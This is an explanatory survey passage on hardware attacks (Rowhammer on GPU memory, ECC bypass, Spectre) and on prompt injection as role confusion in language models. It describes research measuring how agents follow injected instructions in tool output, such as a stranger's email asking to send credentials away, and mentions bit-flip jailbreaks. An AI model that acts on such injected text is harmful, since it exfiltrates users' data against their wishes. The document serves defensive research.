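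The simplest remedy is to refresh every row more often, but refreshing takes time that programs could use for reading and writing. *GDDRHammer* gives figures for GDDR6, a type of memory made for graphics cards. This memory refreshes each row every 32 milliseconds and needs at least 46.75 nanoseconds between activations in the same bank (a section of the chip that opens one row at a time). That allows roughly 680,000 activations between refreshes, about 60 times the 11,000 that typically cause a flip, so ruling out flips by refresh alone would mean refreshing about 60 times as often.

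Manufacturers chose to refresh only the rows at risk, using a method called target row refresh that arrived with DDR4. The memory chip detects rows that programs activate unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. It can only track a few rows at once or sample some of the activations, and attackers found that they could evade detection by activating many other rows as well. Hu and colleagues report that one such attack, TRRespass, brought bit flips back on roughly 30 per cent of DDR4 modules.

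The next generation, DDR5, has a better version of the same defence. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered it and found fewer blind spots, spread over many refresh intervals. To use them, an attack has to stay synchronised with thousands of refreshes, which earlier techniques failed to do. The Phoenix attack detects missed refreshes and corrects its timing. It caused bit flips on all 15 DDR5 devices the researchers tested. On a production machine with default settings, it gained root access (full administrator control) in as little as 109 seconds.

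The 109 seconds is the best time, not an average. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* adds that the machine was an off-the-shelf workstation with a recent AMD processor and SK Hynix memory, and that work on other hardware was continuing. On the Phoenix team's test machines, tripling the refresh rate stopped the flips and slowed a standard set of processor benchmarks by 8.4 per cent. Tripling is far short of the 60-fold increase above, so it probably worked by disrupting this particular attack, and a better attack might still succeed.

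Error-correcting code (ECC) memory handles bit flips after they happen, using check bits stored alongside the data. Any two valid patterns of data and check bits differ in at least four places. After one flip, the stored pattern is one bit away from the original and at least three from any other valid pattern, so the circuit can restore the original. After two flips, the stored pattern may be equally close to more than one valid pattern, so the circuit can only report an error. Three flips can leave it one bit away from the wrong valid pattern. The circuit then flips that fourth bit, leaving the data wrong, and records an ordinary correction.

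ECC works well against random faults, which rarely hit the same small block three times, but an attacker can keep trying until three faults land in one block. Researchers defeated ECC on DDR3, DDR4 and DDR5 before anyone did so on a graphics card, and Google points out that the designers of current ECC schemes did not intend them as a security measure. Google also considers memory encryption of little use against Rowhammer unless it includes a cryptographic integrity check to detect changes to stored values.

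Per-row activation counting (PRAC) addresses the cause directly by having the chip count each row's activations. When a row's count reaches a set limit, the chip signals the processor's memory controller to pause while the chip refreshes the neighbouring rows. Because the chip counts every row, decoy rows no longer help the attacker. The limit still has to be low enough to protect the weakest cells. Google helped write the PRAC standard, but in an article written before the Phoenix team presented its paper in May 2026, it said that current DDR5 systems did not support PRAC. It expected support in later DDR5 memory and in LPDDR6.

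Processors don't always use the defences that memory standards define. Refresh management, an earlier and simpler scheme, gives memory extra time to refresh when a bank is busy. Hu and colleagues cite studies which found that processors with DDR5 never send the necessary command, even though the memory modules advertise support for it. *Not so Refreshing* describes side-channel attacks on graphics memory that use refresh management, so a feature meant to protect integrity can also threaten confidentiality.

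### Graphics cards and the IOMMU

Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computing for language models, have their own memory and keep their own page tables in it. *GPUHammer* (2025) reported the first Rowhammer bit flips on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory. It found only eight flips, in four banks, after about 30 hours of testing, so GDDR6 looked fairly resistant.

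Hu and colleagues show that this impression came mostly from the earlier attack method. They tested 25 NVIDIA cards with an improved attack and caused bit flips on 16 of 17 RTX A6000 cards. Those 16 cards had between 233 and 4,051 flips per gigabyte of tested memory. None of the eight newer RTX 6000 Ada cards had any.

The number of flips matters because few of them are useful to an attacker. A page-table entry on these cards has 128 bits, and the attack could use a flip in only 16 of them, or 12.5 per cent. The row also has to be in the right position in memory, and 9.2 per cent of the observed flips met both conditions. After a suitable flip was found, the attack took an average of 63.2 seconds over 100 trials to gain access to all memory on the card and all of the computer's main memory.

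Anyone who controls the card's page table can also reach the computer's main memory. Each entry in the table has a field that specifies whether an address is in the card's own memory or in main memory, and changing this field can send the card's reads and writes to main memory. The processor's page table doesn't prevent this, because it governs memory access by programs running on the processor, and these requests come from the card.

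In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues reached the same result differently, by altering an entry in the page directory, the level above the page table, so that it pointed to a false page table they had made. They also showed that the problem extends to an ordinary desktop card, the GeForce RTX 3060, where their demonstration gained root access to the computer. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, reports 1,171 bit flips on that card and 202 on a workstation model.

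Both GDDRHammer and GeForge needed the computer's IOMMU to be off. An IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. It uses a table that the operating system controls and keeps outside the card's memory, so bit flips on the card can't change it. If the IOMMU is on, a hijacked card can still read and write everything in its own memory, but it can reach only the areas of main memory that the operating system has opened to it. Schneier notes that BIOS settings leave the IOMMU off by default.

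Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, attacked an RTX A6000 with the IOMMU on. They also gained control of the card's memory, which was already serious for anyone sharing the card. In one test, another program used the card for cryptographic key exchanges, and the attackers recovered the private key in 44 of 1,000. In main memory, though, they could reach only the buffers the card uses to communicate with its driver, the kernel-mode software that operates the card.

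To get further, they needed bugs in the driver, and they found dozens of places where it used values from these buffers without checking them. Its developers had assumed that only trusted parts of the card would write there. One such value determined how much data the driver copied. By supplying a false value, the researchers caused a buffer overflow in the kernel, which they used to obtain root access. The IOMMU worked correctly throughout, since the card never accessed anything outside the permitted buffers. Lin and colleagues recommend that the driver treat everything from the card as untrusted and check it before use, which would have confined the attack to the card.

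### Error correction on graphics cards

All of these attacks on graphics cards assumed that ECC was off, as it often is. On GDDR6 cards, ECC takes up 6.25 per cent of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10 per cent. GPUBreach found two cloud providers that left it off by default. NVIDIA's main advice was to turn it on.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, tested that advice. Unlike earlier attacks on graphics cards, theirs activated the rows next to the target much more often than the decoys. With ECC off, four models of workstation card (the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000) produced about 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte. At that rate, several flips sometimes fall in the same 16-byte block, the unit that ECC protects on these cards. Across four banks on each card, the researchers counted 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three.

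The researchers could turn ECC on only for the A6000, because the other cards belonged to a cloud provider that did not offer the option. In four of the A6000's 384 banks, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one that it silently "corrected" to a wrong value. That one error was enough for a takeover because ECC did not flag it. The program kept running, and they then used the GPUBreach driver bugs to gain root access with both ECC and the IOMMU on.

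They also exploited some of the errors that ECC had detected. On these cards a detected error stops every program and forces a reset, but only after about 10 milliseconds. During that time the attacking program could still use the corrupted page-table entry, and it needed less than one millisecond to give itself root access. This version of the attack worked only with the IOMMU off. A page fault, by contrast, stops the offending instruction before it has any effect. A check that reports a violation after the action has gone ahead offers much weaker protection, even if it detects every violation.

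The forced reset is also a weakness, because an attacker can trigger it repeatedly. On the A6000, the researchers could cause roughly one reset per hour. They estimate that if each recovery took 20 minutes, as it can in a cloud data centre, the machine would be out of service almost a quarter of the time.

Finding suitable errors for the attack without triggering a reset took about four days on the A6000, although the takeover afterwards took less than two minutes. The A6000 is also the only card on which the paper demonstrates a takeover with ECC on, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says that the takeover worked on all four models.

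The table compares the attacks on the RTX A6000, which all five groups tested. The flip counts come from *GPUThor* by Lin and colleagues, which takes the counts for earlier attacks from the original papers.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte, ECC off | ECC during the attack | IOMMU during the attack | Furthest access shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | 16 | Off | Not relevant | Changes to another program's model weights |
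| GeForge | 18 | Off | Off | Root access, shown on an RTX 3060 |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Off | On | Root access, through driver bugs |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Off | Off | All of main memory |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | On | On for the silent error, off for detected errors | Root access |

GPUThor caused no flips on the tested cards that use HBM (the stacked memory in data-centre GPUs), GDDR6X or newer versions of GDDR6. The Next Web adds GDDR7 to the list. This is good evidence that the published attacks don't work on those cards without changes, but weaker evidence that the memory is immune. As methods improved, the number of flips found in GDDR6 rose from eight to hundreds of thousands in about a year. Hu and colleagues cite work that found Rowhammer flips in HBM2 chips, and NVIDIA says in a security notice that several later generations of its GPUs may be affected.

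NVIDIA's updated guidance from August 2026 recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together and states that a driver update alone cannot fully fix the problem, according to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing resources for research. It also states that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host computer. That is consistent with the attack through detected errors, but the silent error led to root access even with the IOMMU on, so the protection also depends on the driver checking what it receives.

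NVIDIA also advises operators to monitor error counts. A sudden rise could be a sign of an attack, but Lin and colleagues found that the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

### Faults inside the processor

Values can be corrupted in the processor as well as in memory. The processor needs enough voltage to finish each calculation before its clock starts the next one. If the voltage drops too far or the clock runs too fast, some results will be wrong.

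Murdock and colleagues used this effect against Intel's SGX in *Plundervolt* (2020). SGX sets aside protected areas of memory called enclaves, which not even the operating system is supposed to be able to read. Recent Intel processors let privileged software adjust their voltage to save power. With administrator access, the researchers lowered the voltage just enough to cause occasional errors in an enclave's calculations, then worked out encryption keys from the faulty results. SGX encrypts an enclave's memory and checks its integrity, but the check missed these errors because the processor made them before storing the results. Intel responded with updates that disable the voltage control on systems that use SGX.

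The attack required full control of the operating system, which would normally make any further attack pointless. But SGX was meant to protect enclaves even from an attacker with that control, so the attack still counts as a failure of SGX. The attack needed no physical access, unlike the attacks on encrypted memory that tamper with the hardware.

### Bit flips in a language model's memory

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are also stored in memory while it runs, and a single bit flip can change one of them enormously. Many models store each weight in 16 bits, five of which hold an exponent that sets the size of the number. The value 0.5 has the exponent bits 01110. If the first bit flips, they become 11110, and the weight changes to 32,768. The model then multiplies its inputs by a number 65,536 times too large, and the error spreads through every later layer.

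*GPUHammer* found that bit flips could reduce the accuracy of image classifiers by up to 80 percentage points. The attacker needed no access to the model, but had to run a program on the same graphics card. The card also had to have vulnerable memory with ECC off, and the victim's weights had to occupy one of the few cells that flipped.

An attacker using GPUBreach doesn't need that kind of luck, because it gives them control over the card's memory. Lin and colleagues used it to change one instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for the matrix calculations in neural networks. They left the weights alone, so a check on the weights would not have detected the attack. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from between 57 and 80 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, no better than random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. The classifiers still gave answers in the correct form, and their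 running time changed by less than 7 per cent.

The library contained more than 5,000 candidates for that instruction. Trying 1,000 of them at random over 24 hours found none that damaged every model, but a systematic search found one in under two hours. The attacker also had to know which versions of the software the victim was using, and again had to run a program on the same card.

Bit flips can ruin a model's answers, and the GPUBreach paper cites earlier work that used them to jailbreak language models. The weights that hold everything else a model has learned also hold its tendency to refuse a request or to ignore instructions in a stranger's email.

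The trust labels that mark an email as untrusted are also in memory, as is the policy that external enforcement applies. A bit flip could in principle change any of them without altering the email, although none of these five groups tried this. The stranger who writes to the mail assistant can't cause such a flip by sending text, since every attack here required running code on the machine. Another customer of the same cloud provider might be able to run code there if the provider lets customers share a graphics card.

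## Whether a model keeps untrusted text marked as untrusted

The stranger who writes to the mail assistant can succeed without a bit flip, even if the software marks every message in the inbox as untrusted and memory stores those marks correctly. The model's internal vectors may still represent the stranger's sentence as something the user said. Or they may represent its source correctly, and the model may act on it anyway. The assistant forwards the document in both cases, so its behaviour alone can't show which failure occurred. A clearer label could correct the first failure but would do little for the second.

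### Role probes

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined the vectors directly using probes, which are small classifiers that estimate some property of the text, in this case its role, from a model's internal vector for one token. Ordinary conversations would be poor training data for such a probe because user turns both carry user tags and sound like requests, so the probe could learn to recognise the wording rather than the tags.

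The researchers instead took 250 passages of web text, each 1,024 tokens long, and wrapped each one in the tags for five roles in turn: system, user, tool, the model's answer, and the reasoning that many models write before answering. The words were the same each time, so the probe could distinguish the versions only by the tags' effect on the vectors. The trained probe gives each token a probability for every role, and the probabilities for the user and reasoning roles are the token's "user score" and "reasoning score".

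Ye and colleagues first tried the probes on a short conversation with gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's downloadable models, about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged a reasoning score of 85 per cent. When the researchers deleted all the tags, the score was 83 per cent. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, it was 85 per cent, and the same tokens had a user score of only 2 per cent. The wording alone produced the high reasoning score, and contradictory tags had almost no effect on it. The researchers call this role confusion, meaning that the model internally represents text as having the role it resembles rather than the role its tags assign.

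Because one conversation is weak evidence, the test was repeated with 200 conversations on four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. User-written text had average user scores of 84 to 100 per cent inside user tags. Inside tool tags, where a stranger's email would appear, its user scores were still 76 to 88 per cent, and its tool score never exceeded 20 per cent.

The tags had some effect. On gpt-oss-20b, moving the text from user tags to tool tags lowered its user score from 99.7 to 87.6 per cent and raised its tool score from zero to 9.3 per cent. The data from Ye and colleagues support the claim that wording moves the vectors much further than tags do in the directions the probe measures. They don't establish the paper's conclusion that the boundary between roles doesn't exist inside the model, because a probe trained on text whose wording and tags disagree might still recover the tag.

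Text's position, like its wording, can override its tag. The researchers removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt at token 100. On gpt-oss-20b, the prompt's system score was about 5 per cent, while untagged text at the start scored close to 100 per cent. The model had apparently learned that system prompts come first. SecAlign's training taught models a similar shortcut, which was to ignore whatever instruction came last.

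### Confusion and attack success

A high user score matters for the mail assistant only if it leads to harmful actions. To test this, Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attacks on an agent built on gpt-oss-20b, which was asked to summarise a web page and had access to a file of simulated credentials. Every attack contained the same request to send the file away, and only the surrounding text varied. They measured the request's user score before the model began to respond. The attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time in the group with the lowest scores and 70 per cent of the time in the group with the highest.

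The surrounding text might have made some attacks more persuasive for reasons unrelated to role. In a regression that also accounted for the role this text suggested, each additional 10 percentage points of user score was still associated with about 1.8 times the odds of success. In a separate jailbreak experiment, another model reworded the attack text while keeping its argument. The average success rate across the tested models fell from 61 to 10 per cent, and on gpt-oss-20b the text's reasoning score fell from 79 to 29 per cent. This is good evidence that wording causes attacks to succeed, but weaker evidence that it does so only through role confusion, because rewording may change more than the apparent role.

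Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested an adapted role probe on two other models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. The probe measured how strongly untrusted text resembled a system prompt inside the model. They used 2,000 attacks on each model and 1,000 harmless inputs, and scored the probe by the chance that it ranked a random attack above a random harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Qwen, the probe scored 0.822 for attacks that succeeded and 0.631 for attacks that failed. On Gemma, it scored 0.802 and 0.757.

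Attention Tracker, which measures how far a model's attention moves away from the user's instruction, predicted success better, scoring 0.949 and 0.887 for successful attacks on the two models. A detector trained only to notice injected text did better on failed attacks. On Qwen, it scored 0.898 for those and 0.637 for successful ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection is easy to recognise and reject, while a subtler one may influence the response without standing out. Their successful and failed attacks also differed in wording and type, so the scores don't show what caused the success.

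They also describe earlier work on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, in which Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns that contained an injection and that their probe had flagged. In 47 per cent of these, the model explicitly recognised the risk but still took an action that did nothing to defend against it, so mistaking the source of the text can't fully explain those turns. Some attacks probably succeed because the model mistakes the source, and others because it identifies a suspicious source and carries on.

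### A correct rule that models don't learn

Ye and colleagues mostly blame style, but *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that models infer roles from both content (what a passage says and how it sounds) and structure (the tokens and formatting around it). Models differ in which they rely on more, and attacks that used both misleading content and misleading structure worked against every model tested.

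This is surprising, because there is a reliable way to find the role of any passage wherever the software keeps real role tags out of messages. A model only has to look back to the last special token and read the role name that follows it. Edelman and colleagues argue that a transformer with just two layers could do this. But in normal training conversations, guessing from content or approximate structure gives the same answer almost every time. Training therefore does little to favor the reliable rule, and the difference appears only when an attacker writes text whose content or structure conflicts with its role tag.

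The researchers measured this on simulated office tasks from AgentDojo, a standard test environment for agents. Models refuse some harmful requests even when they come from the user, so the researchers sent each request twice, once as the user and once inside a tool's output. A model that distinguished the two roles would follow requests in tool output far less often.

| Model | Followed when the user sent the request | Followed when a tool's output contained it |
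|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

The source of the request made almost no difference for three of the six models. The test favored the attacker because the software passed all text through unaltered. A front end like StruQ's, which strips out imitation markers, would remove part of the misleading structure but leave the misleading content.

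Training against known attacks may only change which cue a model relies on. Edelman and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist attacks based on content, but it remained vulnerable to attacks based on structure. In a small artificial model, the same kind of training made the structural weakness worse. A drop in the success rate of familiar attacks is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to follow its labels.

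### Probes on ASIDE and Heads of Security

The teams behind ASIDE and *Heads of Security* both used probes to see what became of their labels inside the model.

Zverev and colleagues trained probes to tell instruction tokens from data tokens at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts in which individual words gave no easy clue. In an ordinary model, the probes could separate the two reliably only after several layers. With ASIDE's rotation, they were 100 per cent accurate at the input and stayed more accurate in the later layers than with any other design tested. With segment embeddings, they were also 100 per cent accurate at the input, but their accuracy later fell to roughly the level of the ordinary model.

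The experiments also measured how often tokens activated an internal direction that distinguishes instructions from other text. In the ordinary model, 39 per cent of the tokens in injected instructions activated it, compared with 15 per cent under ASIDE. For data tokens in general, the figures were 12 and 5 per cent. Rotating the embeddings therefore made injected tokens less likely to register as part of an instruction, but some still did.

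In the same model, ASIDE cut the success rate of one set of indirect attacks from 13.6 to 4.1 per cent, but cut the rate for another set only from 43.3 to 41.3 per cent. The rotation was equally clear in both sets, so a recoverable label was not enough to stop the model from following injected text.

*Heads of Security* applied Ye and colleagues' method to gpt-oss-20b on AgentDojo tasks. The ordinary model's vectors often failed to identify tool output as such. The learned gates improved this considerably across the layers and lowered the user score of injected instructions. These results fit the idea that less role confusion means fewer successful attacks. But the gates treat tool text differently in every layer, which may leave a trace that a probe can detect. Better probe accuracy could partly reflect that trace, so the attack tests remain the more important evidence.

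### The inseparability theorem

Pant and colleagues approach the problem mathematically. Their inseparability theorem concerns control decisions, such as whether to refuse a request, authorise a tool or write to memory. They treat a model as a function that takes a sequence of embeddings and gives each possible action a probability. If s is the trusted instruction, u is the untrusted text and C(s, u) stands for the probabilities of the control decisions, their security property requires that

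if u and u′ mean the same thing, then C(s, u) = C(s, u′)

Under Semantic-Faithful Control, a mail assistant can respond to what a stranger's message says, but its decision to send an email must not depend on how the message is worded.

The theorem applies to models that process trusted and untrusted text through the same layers, have no permanent mechanism to keep the two apart, and base their control decisions on those shared layers. It also assumes that the vectors for trusted and untrusted text overlap. Two further assumptions, needed only for a side result about how changes in the untrusted text reach the output, rule out unusual weights that would cancel every such change.

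The proof begins with the difficulty of recovering a text's source from its vectors. This depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the vectors of trusted and untrusted text:

TV = ½ · Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|

Here P(z) and Q(z) are the probabilities that trusted and untrusted text produce the vector z. TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If both sources are equally common, the best possible classifier makes errors at the rate

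error = ½ · (1 − TV)

Suppose a model had only three internal states. State A occurs for 90 per cent of trusted tokens and no untrusted ones, state B occurs for 90 per cent of untrusted tokens and no trusted ones, and state C occurs for the remaining 10 per cent of each. The total variation distance (TV) is then ½ × (0.9 + 0.9 + 0) = 0.9. The classifier is always right about A and B but has to guess about C, where it is wrong half the time, so it misclassifies 5 per cent of all tokens. The formula gives the same error rate, ½ × (1 − 0.9) = 0.05.

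That figure is for ordinary text, but an attacker may choose text whose vectors resemble those of trusted text. The closer the resemblance, the lower TV becomes, and at TV = 0 the classifier can only guess. Pant and colleagues give a version of the formula for this case. They expect TV to fall as attackers use more computing power, but they don't prove that it does.

Pant and colleagues next argue in their proof that untrusted text enters the calculation of control decisions whenever the model attends to it at all, as it must to summarise an email. Finally, they argue that training can cover only some of a message's possible phrasings, and that correct decisions on those don't logically imply correct decisions on the rest. They conclude that no mechanism inside the shared layers can guarantee the property for every input.

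### What the theorem proves

The argument about training is sound as a claim about what examples can certify. But near the end of the proof, Pant and colleagues go from saying that equal decisions aren't guaranteed to saying that the decisions differ, which doesn't follow. A model that gave every message the same refusal would satisfy Semantic-Faithful Control perfectly, even with shared embeddings. Such a model would be useless, but it shows that sharing layers doesn't by itself make the property impossible. For a useful model, analyzing the weights could in principle certify what examples cannot.

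The property also matches prompt injection only loosely. An assistant that forwarded documents whenever anyone asked by email, however they worded the request, would satisfy the property and still be insecure. An assistant would violate it if a rewording changed the chance of a forbidden tool call from one in a trillion to two in a trillion. Almost any real model probably violates the property in this strict sense, and we can infer little from that about how often an attack would work.

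The source-recovery step is also less general than it looks. Identical tokens start with identical embeddings, but their later vectors also depend on context. Edelman and colleagues' two-layer rule would let a model identify the source of every token from its context, as long as the software kept special tokens out of messages. Pant and colleagues assume that the later vectors overlap, and support this with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B. They compared 300 samples of system prompts with 300 of user messages using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two sets of vectors. The distance rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at layer 31.

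Two sets of vectors can be entirely separate and still be only a moderate distance apart by this measure, so the figures don't establish an overlap and can't be used as values of TV. The two sets also came from different texts, which mixes the effect of wording with that of source. Role probes avoid this by using the same text under every tag.

Pant and colleagues also tested behaviour by giving Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B strict rules for a financial service and trying five injection techniques on each. Both models refused all five. The injections changed the length and framing of the answers, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't directly violate their property. For evidence that injections can turn refusals into compliance, they rely on attacks published by other groups. Their own ten failed attempts don't show that the models are safe. If the attempts were independent, the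 true success rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

Pant and colleagues exempt three kinds of design from the theorem: separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, hard masks between them, and external policy engines that make the control decisions. These exemptions make sense where the barrier keeps untrusted text out of the decision. Pant and colleagues also exempt ASIDE, because attackers can't forge the rotation it applies to untrusted text. But the rotated text still reaches the calculation that chooses actions. Although ASIDE avoids the problem of recovering the text's source, the model must still learn from a finite set of examples what the rotation means, and nothing in the design forces later layers to preserve the rotation, which they require of a permanent label.

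*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) gives a definition that requires a trusted component to classify text by its origin, not its content, in a way that can be checked before anything runs. It also requires that nothing classified as data can trigger an operation reserved for commands. ASIDE's labels come from software, so they can meet the requirement about origin. But its construction does nothing to stop data from triggering reserved operations, and the attack results confirm that ASIDE doesn't meet that requirement.

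Bhattarai and Vu have their own theorem that any separation a model learns from content alone can be fooled with a probability above zero. That probability could be as small as one in 10^100. They say explicitly that the theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't predict that every deployment will be compromised.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) shows how much such proofs depend on their conditions. It considers a wrapper that rewrites prompts before they reach the model. The wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged and is continuous, which means that small changes in a prompt cause only small changes in the rewritten version. Suppose prompts are points on a line, and those below 1 are safe. The wrapper must leave 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 unchanged and, because it is continuous, it must also leave 1 unchanged, even though 1 is at the threshold rather than below it. The result doesn't cover systems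 that can reject a prompt, as many real filters do.

### Flipped permissions and overridden labels

A Rowhammer attack on a page table changes the permission itself, and the processor, working as designed, enforces the altered permission. In role confusion, the software's label stays the same, but the model gives it too little weight against other cues. An auditor could detect a flipped permission by comparing the page-table entry with the value the kernel wrote, but the same check on the mail assistant's labels would find nothing wrong. Error-correcting memory and better-protected labelling code therefore help against bit flips, but not against role confusion.

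The comparison works better if we match the software's label to the permission the kernel intended, and the model's internal vectors to the memory cells that store that permission. The stranger shifts the vectors through text alone, without editing the label, just as the Rowhammer attacker disturbs the page table without writing to it. So it isn't enough to ask whether an attacker can edit the label.

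The analogy to a flipped bit is limited because nothing in the model has broken. A flipped bit differs from the correct value, which the kernel wrote, but no specification defines the correct value of a model's vectors, so there is no damaged value to restore. The model computes them by weighing several cues, as it learned to do in training, where those cues nearly always agreed.

Edelman and colleagues propose something close to the auditor's check. The software knows each message's true role, so a probe can compare it with the role the model's vectors indicate and flag a mismatch. Their probes, trained on conversations made of random tokens, separated clean conversations from attacked ones almost perfectly. Gupta and Tembey's adapted role probe did much worse, though it looked for a different role in differently formatted prompts. Both kinds of probe produce a score, so someone has to choose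 a threshold that balances missed attacks against false alarms.

Correcting the internal role would not guarantee safe behaviour either. A processor blocks every forbidden access once the right permission is back in the page table, but a model can represent the source of a text correctly and still follow instructions in it. The attacks on ASIDE and the turns in which Qwen3-8B recognised the risk both suggest this. The role seems to be only one of several pieces of evidence that affect whether the model follows the text.

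A single corrupted label is more dangerous under external enforcement than in ASIDE, because external enforcement follows its labels as strictly as a processor follows its page table. In ASIDE, a bit flip in one token's label would remove the rotation from one word of the stranger's message, which would probably make little difference. Under external enforcement, a bit flip that marked a stranger's address as approved for the recipient field could cause the gate to let the email through.

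## Leaks through shared processor state

Rowhammer changes the values that a processor's checks depend on. Other attacks breach confidentiality without changing anything in the victim's memory. A program learns what is in memory it has no permission to read, even though the page table is correct and the processor refuses every access it should. These attacks work because programs on the same machine share parts of the processor that the permission rules don't cover.

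One of those parts is the cache, a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data. Fetching a value from main memory can take several hundred clock cycles, far more than from the cache, so a program can tell which data is in the cache by timing its own reads. If another program brought the data in or pushed it out, the timing also reveals something about that program.

### Traces of discarded work

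Processors use speculative execution to avoid waiting for slow reads. At a branch, where the next instruction depends on a value that hasn't arrived yet, the processor consults its branch predictor, a set of tables that record what earlier branches did. It saves its registers and continues along the predicted path, often for nearly 200 instructions. If the prediction is wrong, it restores the registers.

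When a processor discards an instruction it has already executed, it restores the registers but not the cache. *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated the resulting leak with a small test program that set aside 256 pages of memory, one for each value a byte can have. An instruction that the processor later discarded read the page whose number matched a particular byte. The researchers then timed a read from every page. Only page 84 came back quickly, because it was in the cache, so the byte was 84.

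### Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown breaks the isolation between ordinary programs and the kernel. Operating systems used to include the kernel's memory in every program's page table, marked as off limits in user mode, because this made system calls faster. On the affected Intel processors, a program that tried to read kernel memory got a page fault, but before the fault took effect, the processor had already passed the value to later instructions, which left a trace in the cache. Lipp and colleagues read kernel memory this way at up to 503 kilobytes per second. On Linux and OS X the kernel maps all physical memory, so they could read other programs' data too. The main repair, KAISER, takes most of the kernel's memory out of each program's page table. Researchers had designed it to stop attackers from locating the kernel, and *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) explains that it also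 happened to remove Meltdown's target.

Spectre makes the victim program read secrets it has permission to read, at a point where its code should have prevented the read. Suppose a program checks that a requested position lies within a list before reading from it. After many valid requests, the processor predicts that the check will pass. An attacker then requests a position far outside the list, and the processor speculatively reads whatever is stored there while it waits for the list's length. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this on Intel, AMD and Arm-based processors. KAISER does not help, because the read violates no permission. However, a Spectre attacker has to find suitable code in each victim, whereas Meltdown requires no knowledge of the program under attack.

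The example with the list is Spectre's first variant. The second, Spectre v2, exploits indirect branches, which are jumps to an address the program computes as it runs. The predictor records where these jumps went before. If programs share the predictor, an attacker can train it so that the victim's branch speculatively jumps to code that leaks a secret. As in code reuse, that code is a legitimate part of the victim's own program.

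Kocher and colleagues saw no easy remedy. Blocking speculation after every branch would severely slow programs, and keeping speculative reads out of the cache would leave other traces, such as how busy the processor's arithmetic units are. They described any countermeasure in software or microcode (the updatable instructions inside a processor) as a stop-gap. Later events have supported their assessment, at least for Spectre v2.

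### Eight years of repairs to Spectre v2

The history in *TONTOU* (Trujillo and Yan, 2026) begins with retpoline, which replaced the kernel's indirect jumps with return instructions. A return sends the processor back to where it was before the current routine. The processor predicts returns from a separate short list, the return stack buffer, and retpoline put a harmless entry at the top of this list just before each return. This defence depended on the processor always using that entry, but Retbleed showed in 2022 that it didn't. On Intel processors, the list could run out, and the processor then fell back on a predictor that attackers could train. On AMD processors, attackers could get the same result by creating a collision in the table of branch destinations.

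AMD's next repair sent every return in the kernel through one shared return instruction, and cleaned the predictor's entry for that instruction each time the processor entered the kernel. The repair relied on attackers being unable to interfere once the kernel was running. But AMD's predictor could predict a branch at an address where the code contained none. Before the processor detected the mistake, a predicted call that wasn't in the code could add an address to the return stack buffer. Inception, published in 2023, used this to fill the buffer with addresses chosen by the attacker while the kernel was running. AMD responded with Safe RET, which makes a real call immediately before every return, so that the buffer's top entry is harmless when the processor uses it.

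Intel relied more on hardware. Its newer processors don't use branch destinations learned in user mode to predict branches in the kernel. In 2022, *Branch History Injection* showed that isolating the destinations was not enough. The predictor also uses a record of recently taken branches to choose among its stored destinations, and that record still carried over from user mode into the kernel. An attacker could therefore influence which of the kernel's own destinations the predictor picked. Intel responded by clearing the record on entry to the kernel or, on newer processors, isolating it in hardware.

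All of this isolation assumes that an attacker has to train the predictor from outside the kernel. In 2025, *Training Solo*, by the VUSec group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, showed that an attacker can make the kernel train the predictor itself. Linux lets any program give the kernel a small filter that restricts which system calls the program can make. An attacker can choose a filter that shapes the branch history inside the kernel, where isolation from user mode makes no difference. VUSec used this to read kernel memory at 1.7 kilobytes per second, on processors as recent as Intel's latest generation at the time.

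VUSec's tests also uncovered two faults in how Intel had built the isolation. On some processors, direct branches, whose destinations never change, could train the predictions for indirect ones. One fault allowed a faster attack, which leaked data at 17 kilobytes per second. Engineers could fix the faults by updating microcode and moving indirect branches to safer positions in memory. Self-training is harder to remove, because it would work even if the isolation were perfect. Intel added an instruction that stops earlier branch history from influencing later predictions, but software developers have to put it in the right places.

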